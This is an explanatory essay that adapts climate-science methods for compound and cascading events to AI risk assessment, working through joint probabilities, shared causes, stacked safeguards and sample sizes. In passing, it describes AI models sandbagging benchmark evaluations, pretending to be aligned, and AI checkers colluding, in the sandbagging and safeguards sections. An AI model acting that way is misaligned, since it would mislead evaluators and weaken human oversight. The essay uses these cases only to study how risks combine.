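# Assessing compound and cascading AI harms with methods from climate extreme research

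## What compound and cascading harms are, and how climate research classifies them

A compound event is a combination of drivers or hazards that together contribute to harm, whether or not one of them causes another. A cascading harm spreads because one failure causes or worsens the next. Climate scientists have put a lot of work into measuring how often hazards combine, such as heat with drought or a storm surge with heavy rain, and how much worse the pair is than either alone. The field is young. Brett, White and colleagues (2025), in *The growth in compound weather and climate event research*, found fewer than 20 papers a year on the subject before 2018 and 116 in the year to June 2022.

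The French wheat harvest of 2016 is an example of the disasters these researchers study. *Causes and implications of the unforeseen 2016 extreme yield loss* (Ben-Ari, Boé and colleagues, 2018) examines the 27 departments that grow about two thirds of the country's wheat. The late autumn of 2015 was abnormally warm there, and the following spring was abnormally wet. Both conditions were beyond the 95th percentile of the record, but neither was a drought or a heatwave, which normally cause farmers the largest losses. Yields were 27.7% below trend, the worst loss in over half a century. Forecasts made just before the harvest were still about 2 tonnes per hectare too high.

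The damage came from the combination of a mild December and a wet spring. In the statistical model that Ben-Ari and colleagues fitted, the probability of losing more than a tenth of the crop is 0.12 when December has twenty cool days and spring rain is average. It rises to 0.20 if December has only ten cool days, or if the spring is wet. With both, the probability is 0.51, while adding the two separate increases would give only 0.28. The model predicts a high risk for 2016 even when fitted without that year's data, though the researchers had chosen its variables after seeing what happened in 2016.

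AI systems could in principle fail like this, with several modest faults adding up to a serious one. The main climate tools (joint probabilities, copulas and storylines) might help estimate that risk, for which AI risk assessment does not yet have a settled method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists modelling interdependent risks as an unsolved problem, and according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), assessors often analyse paths to harm one at a time.

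### Drivers, hazards and impacts

Climate researchers split a disaster into parts, which matters because the parts can combine at different points. A hazard is something that can do damage, such as a flood or a heatwave. Brett and colleagues add that a hazard need not be extreme, provided it could trigger an impact. A driver, such as a tropical cyclone, produces the hazard. Brett and colleagues also use the term "modulator" for slow background states of the climate, such as El Niño, that change how often and where drivers occur.

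The glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (the IPCC's *Annex I*) defines exposure as the presence of people, livelihoods or property in places where a hazard could harm them. Vulnerability is how easily they are harmed when the hazard occurs, and impact is the consequence. A storm over empty ocean has no impact because nothing is exposed to it. *Global hotspots for the occurrence of compound events* similarly notes that not every compound event hurts anyone.

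These terms apply fairly easily to AI. Suppose a hospital uses a model to suggest drug doses. A software update that changes how the model reads units is the driver, and the wrong doses it then suggests are the hazard. The exposure is the patients on the wards that use the model. Their vulnerability depends partly on whether a pharmacist checks each dose, and the impact is the injuries that result.

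Vulnerability may deserve the most attention when assessing cascades. The IPCC describes cascading impacts as sequences of secondary events whose impact is much larger than the initial damage, and associates them more with the size of the vulnerability than with the size of the hazard. If that holds for AI, a log of model errors will be a poor guide to cascading harm unless someone also records what depended on the model.

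### Four types of compound event

*A typology of compound weather and climate events* (Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard classification, which has four types. The AI counterpart given here for each type is hypothetical.

In a preconditioned event, an earlier condition makes a later hazard worse. The group's slides, *A typology of compound climate and weather events*, use the example of a "false spring": a warm winter and early spring bring maple leaves out too soon, and then a late frost damages them. An AI equivalent would be an office whose staff have relied on an AI tool for so long that they have lost the skill of working without it. When the tool goes down, the office can't cope, even though the outage may be no longer than one five years earlier. Neither the warm weather nor the reliance on the tool would have been recorded as a problem at the time.

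A multivariate event has several drivers or hazards acting at the same time in the same place. The usual example is drought and heat in the same summer, which together cause crop losses, timber losses and wildfires. In the AI version, a model produces a wrong output and its safety filter fails on the same request. Both failures are needed for harm, because a working filter would have blocked the output, and a filter failure does no harm if the output is correct.

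Temporally compounding events are hazards that hit the same place in succession. In the slides' example, a string of heavy rainfalls over a few weeks made Lago Maggiore, a lake in the southern Alps, flood. An AI equivalent would be repeated attacks on a system before its operators have repaired the damage from the first. The interval between attacks matters as much as their number, since attacks a week apart don't compound if repairs take a day.

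Spatially compounding events happen in several connected places, and their effects add up. El Niño can bring drought to South Africa and northeast Brazil, and drought and heat to North America, so that maize fails in all three. An AI equivalent would be many hospitals using the same model, with a flaw that makes it misread a certain kind of scan. Each hospital sees a handful of errors and may think little of them, but the total is large. The hospitals can be on different continents because they are connected by the model they share.

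Zscheischler and colleagues accept that some events fit more than one type. For example, Brett and colleagues count the French harvest as both multivariate and temporally compounding, while van den Hurk, White and colleagues (2023), in *Consideration of compound drivers and impacts in the disaster risk reduction cycle*, list it as multivariate only. AI incidents would presumably be just as hard to classify, so the typology is probably more useful for suggesting what to look for than for counting incidents by type.

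Researchers have also studied the types unevenly. Of the 388 events in the review by Brett and colleagues, 72% were multivariate, 12% temporally compounding, 4% spatially compounding and 3% preconditioned, and the rest were mixtures. So researchers have applied climate methods mostly to hazards that strike one place together, and much less to the spatial type, which looks like the closest match for many organisations depending on a few AI models.

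There is decent evidence that combinations of hazards matter for losses. In *Compounding hazards increase flood economic losses across Europe*, Ronco, Tilloy and colleagues (2026) classed 959 of 1,349 European floods from 1981 to 2020 as compound, including every flood in the costliest 1%. But their criteria are broad (a windstorm up to 56 days before the flood counts), and they point out that larger floods are more likely to meet the criteria simply because of their size. Under an equally broad definition for AI, nearly every serious incident would be compound, so classing one as compound would explain very little.

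### The probability of two failures

The marginal probability of a failure is its probability taken alone. The joint probability of two failures is the probability that both occur. Two failures A and B are independent if the occurrence of one tells us nothing about the other, and in that case the joint probability is the product of the marginal ones:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Suppose a model gives a wrong output on 1% of tasks and a filter fails on 1% of tasks. Both fail on one task in 10,000 if the failures are independent, and on one in 100 if they always occur together. The marginal probabilities are the same in both cases, so testing the model and the filter separately, however thoroughly, cannot show which case holds, and an estimate of how often both fail could be off by a factor of 100.

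Real systems are likely to fall somewhere between. Suppose one task in ten is hard, and the model and the filter each fail on 10% of the hard tasks, independently of each other, and on none of the easy ones. Each still fails on 1% of tasks overall. Both fail on 10% × 10% = 1% of the hard tasks, so the joint probability across all tasks is 1 in 1,000. This is called conditional independence, because the failures are independent once a third factor C, here difficulty, is fixed.

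P(A and B, given C) = P(A, given C) × P(B, given C)

Multiplying the two overall rates while ignoring difficulty would give a result wrong by a factor of ten, even though neither failure affects the other.

Climate researchers usually express rarity as a return period, the average time between events of at least a given severity. With one task a day, the example gives:

| Relation between the two failures | Joint probability | Return period |
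| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 1 in 10,000 | about 27 years |
| Independent once difficulty is fixed | 1 in 1,000 | about 2.7 years |
| Always together | 1 in 100 | 100 days |

A return period is the average time between events, so an event won't necessarily occur within each one. If days are independent, the chance of at least one event within a single return period is about 63%. The return period also depends on how often the system runs. At a million tasks a day, even the independent failures would coincide about 100 times daily.

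### Why failures coincide

Harms can coincide for three different reasons: by chance, because of a shared cause, or because one failure causes another.

Climate researchers have disagreed about whether events that coincide by chance should count as compound events. Brett and colleagues write that an influential 2014 definition required the events to be statistically dependent, which ruled out cases such as two heavy rainfalls in a row from unrelated atmospheric processes. A 2018 definition, which the IPCC has since adopted, dropped this requirement. The wider definition also seems right for AI, because a patient who gets a wrong dose after a model and a filter both fail is harmed just as much if the two failures were independent.

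A shared cause is one condition that makes several things fail together without any of them causing the others to fail. In January 2012 part of the northern Netherlands came close to flooding this way. The land there lies near sea level and drains by gravity at low tide. More than 60 mm of rain fell in five days on soil that was already saturated, while a storm surge kept the sea too high for drainage through five tides in a row. The authorities ordered precautionary measures, including evacuation. Van den Hurk, van Meijgaard and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of a compounding surge and precipitation event in the Netherlands*, put the return period of the rain at roughly ten years, and that of the surge at about the same. (Multiplying the two to get a hundred years would be a mistake even for unrelated events. A tenth times a tenth is the chance of both in the same year, and they have to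 come in the same few days.)

To find out how much the link between rain and surge mattered, the team simulated 800 years of weather and then shuffled it, pairing the rain from one run with the surge from another. Inland water passed the highest warning level about once in 150 years in the shuffled weather, and more than twice as often in the unshuffled weather. Rain and surge are linked because low-pressure systems bring both, through fronts that drop the rain and northerly winds that pile up the sea, and not because the surge causes the rain. At the very highest water levels the difference disappeared, because the tides mattered more there. So an estimate of dependence made at one level of severity may not hold at another.

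Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, raise the same possibility for AI: if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not estimate how strong the correlation would be.

One harm can lead to another through people's sensible response to the first. *Advancing research on compound weather and climate events* describes an example from Rio de Janeiro in 2014 and 2015. Residents installed water tanks to get through a drought, and researchers later linked the extra tanks to deaths in a severe dengue outbreak. For AI, Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, expects the failure of one component to change how likely connected components are to fail.

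Either a shared cause or a causal link between two failures can raise their joint probability above the product of the marginals, so the joint probability alone can't show which is present. Using two unrelated models helps against a shared flaw, while a check between one system and the next helps against a failure that spreads. A partial test is to hold the suspected shared cause fixed and see whether the dependence disappears, as it does in the example above once the tasks are sorted by difficulty. If some dependence remains, either one failure affects the other or there is another, unmeasured shared cause.

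The four types describe when and where hazards combine but not why, so they do not settle the matter either. Three attacks on one AI system in a week would be temporally compounding whether they came from three unrelated attackers, three people who read about the same weakness, or one intruder using passwords stolen in the first attack.

The tools differ in how much they assume about causes. A copula is a function that joins marginal distributions into one joint distribution and describes all the dependence between them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends copulas for AI on the grounds that they give a more accurate picture of joint risks, but a copula describes only how strongly failures are associated, not why. A cascade model specifies which failures can cause which others, and with what probability. A storyline is a causally consistent account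 of how a past or plausible event unfolds. Researchers don't need to estimate a probability before writing one, so they can write one for an event that has never happened.

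## Finding where AI risk assessments assume independence

An AI risk assessment can assume independence without stating it. The assumption is usually in the arithmetic, or in the step from separate conclusions to an overall one. It may be present where the assessment multiplies probabilities, adds losses across scenarios, credits safeguards one by one, or gives a separate verdict for each area of risk. Some of these steps are valid however strongly the events depend on each other, so finding one doesn't prove that the assessment assumes independence.

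*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* reports that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. Its only cited support is the paper by Perrier, one of its co-authors, so this is an informed opinion, not a survey result. Readers have to check whether a particular assessment has the problem.

### Multiplied probabilities

For any three events, whatever the relation between them, the probability that all three occur is

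P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

This is the chain rule of probability. It doesn't require the events to be independent, because each factor is conditional on the earlier events. An assessor assumes independence only by dropping those conditions and writing P(A) × P(B) × P(C). So we need to find out what the person who estimated each factor took as given.

The likelihood formula in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* passes this test. As *The Role of Risk Modeling* reports it, the formula has three factors:

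P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

The last factor is conditional only on misuse, which is enough because misuse requires the capability to exist. Suppose the capability has a 50% chance of existing, misuse has a 20% chance given the capability, and harm has a 10% chance given misuse. The scenario then has a probability of 1%. An assessor could still mistakenly multiply the marginal probabilities, which are 10% for misuse and 1% for harm. That would give 50% × 10% × 1% = 0.05%, which is twenty times too low.

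The formula covers one scenario at a time. If two scenarios need the same capability, multiplying their probabilities counts the uncertainty about that capability twice. Even if the scenarios have nothing else in common, the product is half the correct joint probability when the capability has a 50% chance of existing, and a tenth when it has a 10% chance. The framework has assessors consider correlation when they build scenarios, as one of several ways a risk can grow, but the formula has no term for it. The framework also gathers the estimates for all the assessed risks into one report card, which readers should check for shared capabilities.

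### Nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give a much more detailed example. They estimate the yearly economic damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, they multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. They do this for attackers with no useful AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that can solve all the tasks in two hacking benchmarks.

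An attack in these models consists of several steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, and it succeeds only if every step does. The probability of success is a product:

P(attack succeeds) = product over all steps of P(this step succeeds, given the previous step and the AI's benchmark score)

This is a version of the chain rule, so multiplying the probabilities doesn't in itself assume independence. But the full chain rule takes all the earlier steps as given, and here the experts take only the previous one. Murray and colleagues justify this shortcut by pointing out that an attack fails if any of its steps fails. That alone isn't enough. The shortcut is exact if "the previous step succeeded" means that every step up to that point succeeded. If it means only that the one step worked, the shortcut assumes that earlier steps carry no further information about the next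 one, which is a form of conditional independence.

The difference can be large. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers always pass steps one and three, unskilled ones always fail them, and everyone has a 50% chance of passing step two, so a quarter of attacks succeed. An expert who imagines an attack that has already passed steps one and two will put step three at 100%, which gives the correct product of 50% × 50% × 100%, or 25%. An expert who is told only that step two succeeded has learned nothing about the attacker's skill and will put step three at 50%, which gives 12.5%. Experts probably do imagine an attack in progress, and the companion paper on method describes the estimates as conditional on success in the previous steps, in the plural. But the wording of the question can change the estimate, so it's worth checking in any assessment of this kind.

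Conditioning on the benchmark score deals with a different problem. A more capable AI helps at many steps at once, so capability is a shared cause of success across them. Murray and colleagues therefore ask for every estimate at several levels of capability, each defined by the hardest benchmark task the AI can solve. Once the level is fixed, the AI's general capability can no longer make the steps succeed or fail together. Other shared causes remain. For example, some target networks have weak defences throughout, which makes every step easier for an attacker.

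In some steps, attackers use the same tactic repeatedly, and succeeding once makes succeeding again more likely. For these steps, Murray and colleagues ask experts for one joint probability covering all the uses. This avoids assuming independence, but experts have to combine the probabilities in their heads, and Murray and colleagues accept that this may make the estimates worse.

They do assume independence where an attacker has two ways to complete a step and can try both. The formula they use is

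P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

and they state that it is for independent A and B. If each method works half the time, the formula gives 75%. If both methods work against exactly the same poorly defended networks, the second adds nothing and the right answer is 50%. So the error here makes the attacker look more successful. When every step has to succeed, ignoring a shared cause makes the attacker look less successful. An assessment that contains both kinds of calculation could be wrong in either direction, and a reader can't tell which from the fact that it ignores dependence.

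In the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe the method behind the nine models. They apply the same assumption to whole attack paths. If several routes lead to a goal, they treat the routes as succeeding or failing independently, except for any shared steps, which the calculation handles directly. They considered using copulas for cases where events are associated but nobody can identify the cause, but left them out of the cyber models for simplicity.

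They also note that the models contain no covariance between the number of attackers and the probability of success, although more attackers will probably try a method that is more likely to work. Suppose there are equal chances of 100 attackers with a 10% success rate and 300 attackers with a 30% success rate, and that each attacker tries once. The expected number of successes is the average of 10 and 90, which is 50. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives only 40. The benchmark score should account for part of this link, because a stronger AI raises the experts' estimates of both quantities, but it won't account for criminals who join in because they have read about other criminals' profits.

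Errors in these models' estimates can also depend on each other. An expert who is too pessimistic about one step is likely to be too pessimistic about the next. Murray and colleagues allow for this in their simulation by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time. Suppose one expert estimates a 20% chance of passing each of two steps, and another estimates 80% for each. Drawing from one expert at a time gives a 4% or 64% chance of passing both steps, with an average of 34%. Mixing the experts freely would give an average of 25%, and half the results would be 16%, which matches neither expert's view.

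This is a sensible precaution, but it preserves only the differences between experts and can't correct an error they all share. Shared errors are a particular concern here because human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on small firms. For the other eight, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) answered in the roles of five different experts. Its answers varied less than those of the human experts, which Murray and colleagues say could be genuine agreement or a lack of diversity. All five roles share the model's errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

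### Totals across scenarios

Adding expected losses is much safer than multiplying probabilities. The combined expected loss from two scenarios is the sum of their individual expected losses, whether the scenarios are independent, always occur together or never do. This fails only if the harms amplify each other, so that together they cause more loss than the sum of what each would cause alone.

The probability of a very large total does depend on how likely the scenarios are to happen together. Suppose two scenarios each have a 10% chance per year of causing a $10 billion loss. In the last column of the table, the damage is assumed to be $30 billion higher if both happen in the same year, perhaps because there aren't enough specialists to repair everything.

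| Relation between the scenarios | Expected yearly loss | Chance of both in one year | Expected yearly loss with amplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never in the same year | $2 billion | 0% | $2 billion |
| Independent | $2 billion | 1% | $2.3 billion |
| Always together | $2 billion | 10% | $5 billion |

Risk assessors can ignore dependence between scenarios if they only want the average damage and have good reason to think that the harms don't amplify each other. If they do, dependence affects the average too, because the extra damage occurs only when the scenarios coincide. An insurer or a government that must survive the worst year needs to account for dependence in either case.

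The same reasoning applies to repeated attempts. If attackers make 100 attempts and each has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is one, regardless of how the attempts are related. The chance of at least one success is 63% if the attempts are independent, and 1% if they all succeed or fail together. However, the 1% has to be the average over all the attempts. *The Role of Risk Modeling* describes phishing attackers who use their first 100 failures to design the next attempt. A success rate measured on the early attempts would be too low for the later ones.

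Murray and colleagues do not add up their nine scenarios, so their results don't assume that the scenarios are independent of each other. They explain that they had to define each scenario narrowly to estimate it well, and that covering much more of total cyber risk would take many more models. Adding the nine expected losses would be valid if no loss appears in two scenarios and the harms don't amplify each other. The total would still cover only nine kinds of attack, not all AI-enabled cybercrime.

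Some of the scenarios also lead to others in real life. In one, criminals steal passwords and sell them, and much of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses them for an attack such as ransomware. Murray and colleagues estimated this last stage only roughly. They suggest that future work could connect the password model to a ransomware model, which would turn two separate scenarios into a cascade.

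The published distributions describe how uncertain the experts are about average yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year, so they don't give the chance of an exceptionally bad year either. Being 90% confident that average damage exceeds $1 billion does not mean there is a 90% chance of losing that much next year. If most of the expected damage comes from a rare catastrophe, nearly every year will be below average. Both papers recommend modelling such extreme losses separately.

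All the scenarios can also share the same error. The models treat benchmark scores as accurate measures of what an AI can do. A score will be too low if the testers did not try hard enough to draw out the AI's abilities, or if the AI deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues warn in the methodology paper that this would be "a massive common cause of underestimation of the risk across all risk models". If nine estimates of similar size had independent errors, the errors would partly cancel, and the percentage error in the total would typically be about a third of that in each estimate. If all nine had the same percentage error, the total would have it too.

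### Safeguards credited one by one

Many safety plans rely on several safeguards, so that if one fails another may still work. Engineers call this defence in depth. Its benefit depends almost entirely on whether the safeguards fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten will fail together one time in ten billion if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. In the correlated case, nine of the safeguards add no protection, and a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time would be better than all ten.

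Real safeguards will fall somewhere in this wide range, so an assessment that multiplies their failure rates needs evidence of where they fall. Testing the second safeguard on the attacks that got past the first would provide good evidence, because it measures the conditional probability that the chain rule requires, which separate tests of the two safeguards don't measure.

Dung and Mai ask which safeguards might fail together. They compare seven techniques for alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend, and seven conditions that could defeat them. They call these conditions failure modes. A condition that could defeat several techniques is a possible shared cause. The seven are:

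- **Cost:** developers can't or won't pay what the technique costs, including any loss of performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check each other cooperate instead.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas.
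- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Their table gives these judgements:

| Technique | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback: people rate the model's outputs | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation | |
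| AI feedback: another AI rates them using written principles | The same five, and collusion | |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion | |
| Debate: two AIs argue and a human picks the winner | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation | Cost |
| Representation engineering: researchers alter the model's internal representations | Deception, generalisation | |
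| Scientist AI: a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost | Capability, collusion |
| Iterated amplification: a person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger one | Cost, generalisation | |

The first three techniques fit easily into the usual way of training models, but they have almost the same weaknesses. A developer who used all three would therefore have less protection than if their weaknesses were independent. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since poor generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. It also threatens every other technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

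These are theoretical judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Some are debatable even by the paper's own account. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the discussion they say it may be prone to both. For Scientist AI, the table marks capability as unclear, but in the discussion they count it as a failure mode.

A table like this also can't provide a joint probability, because it doesn't include how likely each condition is or how often a technique would fail if the condition arose. Two techniques that share five unlikely weaknesses could be safer together than two that share one likely weakness. A developer also couldn't combine all seven techniques, because some require different ways of building a model. The comparison leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which might catch failures that the training techniques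 miss. The table is useful for deciding which pairs of safeguards to test together, but estimating joint probabilities would require measuring how often they actually fail together.

A similar problem occurs in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *The Role of Risk Modeling* notes that simple methods of combining confidence in the parts of such an argument often assume that the parts are independent. Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true and the developer is 95% confident in each. Multiplying gives about 60% confidence in the whole argument, but if the claims are either all true or all false, the right figure is 95%. Assuming independence is cautious here, but it can understate the risk when the developer offers several arguments and says that any one of them would be enough. Two arguments that each have a 5% chance of being wrong appear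 to leave a risk of only 0.25%, but if both rely on the same benchmark result, the risk could be close to 5%.

Safeguard failures can also be a shared cause across scenarios. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous capabilities. They suggest that later models could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. That would be reasonable within one scenario, but a single widely shared method of getting past the safeguards could make the attacks in all nine scenarios easier in the same month.

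### Separate verdicts for each area of risk

Many AI risk assessments give separate verdicts on areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, without multiplying any probabilities. These verdicts do not by themselves assume independence, because rating one area "acceptable" does not describe how it relates to another. The problem arises when someone concludes that the whole system is acceptable because each area is.

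The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories analyse "each identified systemic risk" and set measurable tiers for it, based mainly on the model's capabilities.

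Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a developer to describe and justify how it will decide whether each risk "and the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. But it lets the developer choose how to combine the separate risks into an overall one. The estimates for each risk can also be qualitative, and there is no obvious way to add a "moderate" cyber risk to a "moderate" manipulation risk.

The Code covers interactions at an earlier stage, when developers identify risks. One of the characteristics it lists is "Compounding or cascading", defined as "The risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions." A developer could follow this by noting that a risk might cascade, but still estimate that risk on its own. The place to look for an independence assumption is therefore the justification for the overall verdict, which the developer must include in its report on the model. If the justification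 is only that every risk is below its threshold, the developer has not dealt with combinations of risks.

Developers' own frameworks appear to have the same structure. Murray and colleagues describe the usual practice in 2025 as a set of if-then rules, in which the developer applies certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain dangerous capability. They object that this treats capabilities "in isolation, ignoring interactions between capabilities". This is a critic's summary, and individual developers may do more, so each framework should be checked individually. A framework includes a combined assessment if it contains an estimate or argument covering harm from several areas together, or a scenario that uses capabilities from more than one area.

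There is still a good case for separate thresholds as a screening tool. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a developer who sets thresholds in advance can't relax its standards just before a release. Under the Code, a single unacceptable risk should stop the release. Different risks also need different experts and tests. A combined figure would require estimates of dependence that hardly anyone has, and it could let a very safe result in one area hide a dangerous result in another.

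They are also nearly sufficient for some purposes. Suppose each of the four areas has a 1% chance per year of producing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 3.9% if the areas are independent, and it can't be more than 4% however they depend on each other. A developer who wants to limit the chance of any catastrophe at all can add the four figures and compare the total with a limit, but it can't just compare each figure with that limit separately.

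Thresholds work less well when the danger comes from a combination of capabilities. Murray and colleagues note in the methodology paper that a capability may be below the level of concern alone but above it when combined with another. Phishing is a likely example because it takes both technical skill and persuasion. A model that is moderately good at both could stay below the threshold on a separate test of each. One of the nine cyber scenarios combines the two, but Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for persuasion, so they inferred the AI's persuasive ability from its score on hacking tasks. This assumes that the two abilities rise together, which is close to the opposite of assuming independence and needs evidence just as much.

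A developer could keep its separate thresholds and add a short second stage. For each pair of risks, it would ask whether one could trigger the other, whether the same weakness in testing or safeguards could affect both, and whether the two would do more damage together than the total they would do separately. Four risks make only six pairs. Most of the answers would probably be qualitative at first, but they would show which combinations deserve a quantitative estimate.

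## Defining the compound event and finding enough data

An assessor studying two failures together has to define what counts as both happening, then find enough cases that meet the definition. A stricter definition makes cases harder to find.

### Working back from the harm

Climate researchers often start from the damage and work back to the weather, as Bevacqua, De Michele and colleagues (2021) recommend in *Guidelines for Studying Diverse Types of Compound Weather and Climate Events*. Researchers pick one measure of impact, such as crop yield or water level, and look for the conditions that preceded its worst values. Weather conditions can combine in very many ways, most of them harmless, so this limits the analysis to combinations that matter. Bevacqua and colleagues also recommend drawing a diagram of causes and effects, which experts from different fields can discuss.

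One of their case studies tests whether runs of rainy weather set off landslides north of Lisbon. Records for 1956 to 2008 contain 23 landslide events, each with at least five slides on the same date. The team counted every day with more than 9.25 mm of rain, which is far from extreme, and merged rainy days less than three days apart so that no storm counted twice. They then searched 87 periods before each landslide event, from 4 to 90 days long, for an unusually large number of storms, and found such a cluster before 19 of the 23. Searching 87 periods will turn up some clusters by chance, so they also calculated how many landslide events would follow a cluster if storms and landslides were unrelated. The share would rarely exceed 30%.

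All 11 deep landslides followed a cluster of storms, usually spread over more than three weeks. Only 8 of the 12 shallow ones did, and a single downpour can set those off. A study limited to extreme rain in the previous few days would probably have missed the cause of the deep ones.

The same method can be applied to a court ruling that relies on a precedent an AI model made up. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a reported example from an Indian company law tribunal among the latest additions to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. The measure of impact is whether a ruling relies on a case that does not exist. If the citation came from a lawyer's filing, the harm required four failures: the model made up the case, and the lawyer, the opposing side and the court each failed to check it.

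A diagram of this should include conditions that affect several steps at once. In an obscure area of law, the model is probably more likely to invent a case, and people are probably less likely to notice. If the court's clerks check citations with the same model the lawyer used, their check may fail for the same reason as the lawyer's.

Each suspected condition then needs a test. When Bevacqua and colleagues tried to predict poor plant growth from summer weather, adding the amount of spring sunshine improved the predictions for cropland but not for forests. They also compare average conditions in bad years with those in other years, and an AI assessor needs the same kind of comparison. Suppose lawyers wrote 80% of the faulty filings close to a deadline. If they also wrote 80% of all filings close to a deadline, the figure would not be evidence that deadlines contribute to faults.

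### What to count

Suppose a model cites a made-up case in 1% of filings and the lawyer skips the citation check on 1% of filings. A made-up case reaches the court when both happen in the same filing.

The assessor first needs to choose a unit of observation, which could be a task (here, one filing), a deployment (one law firm's use of the model) or a day. If the unit is too large, separate failures will be counted as compound events. Suppose a court receives 50 filings a day and the failures are independent. About 40% of days will have at least one made-up case and about 40% will have at least one skipped check. Both will occur on 16% of days, but in the same filing on only 0.5% of days. On the other days with both failures, the combination is harmless because the unchecked filings contained no made-up cases. The unit should usually be the smallest one in which the two failures can combine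 to do harm, but some questions need a larger one. For a flaw in a model that every firm uses, the right unit may be a version of the model, so 100,000 filings might amount to only three or four observations.

The threshold sets how bad a failure must be to count. *Advancing research on compound weather and climate events* counts a season as hot if it is in the hottest 10% and dry if it is in the driest 10%. For filings, the assessor could count every wrong citation, including a wrong page number, or only citations of nonexistent cases that the argument depends on. The looser threshold gives more data, but much of it will be typing errors. Dependence can also change with severity, as it did in the Dutch study of rain and storm surge, so it's worth trying two or three thresholds.

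Ranking compound events by severity is harder than ranking single ones. A hotter season is more extreme than a cooler one, but a very hot, slightly dry season and a slightly hot, very dry one have no natural order, so they have to be ranked by their impact. Likewise, when an AI system makes up legal cases, one that decides a ruling is worse than ten in a footnote.

A time window that is too short can hide a real link. In Perth, Australia, high river flow tends to arrive three or four days after a high storm surge, because rain takes time to run through the large area the river drains, so extremes of both rarely fall on the same day. Similarly, a court may rule months after the lawyer files, and a study that matched filings and rulings within the same month would miss most of the harm. A very long window can produce false links, because almost any two failures will coincide within it. An assessor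 who tries several windows should correct for the number tried, as the landslide team did.

Finally, the assessor must choose between "both fail" and "either fails". "Both" is right when one working safeguard is enough to prevent the harm, and "either" is right when each failure does damage alone, for example if the model might invent a case or might reveal a client's secrets. Dependence matters most for "both". If two failures that each have a 1% probability always occur together, both occur 100 times as often as they would if they were independent, but the probability that at least one occurs only falls from 1.99% to 1%.

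### How many cases an estimate needs

Suppose the assessor examines n independent filings, and each has a probability p of a joint failure. The estimate of p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by p gives the relative standard error, r, and rearranging gives the sample needed:

n = (1 − p) / (p × r²)

With r at 20%, the 95% range is roughly 40% either side of the estimate. Even this modest precision requires about 2,500 filings for a joint probability of 1%, and about 250,000 for one of 0.01%. Either sample will contain about 25 joint failures. Precision depends almost entirely on the number of joint failures, so a huge sample with only two is still weak evidence about how often they occur.

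A sample with no joint failures still puts an upper limit on their rate. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 filings without a joint failure, an assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

| Joint probability | Filings needed to estimate it (r = 20%) | Filings with no joint failure needed to show the rate is lower |
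| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | about 2,500 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 25,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 250,000 | about 30,000 |

Showing that a joint failure is rarer than some limit takes far fewer cases than measuring its rate. A developer who only needs to know that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 can start with 3,000 filings. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that none will contain a joint failure.

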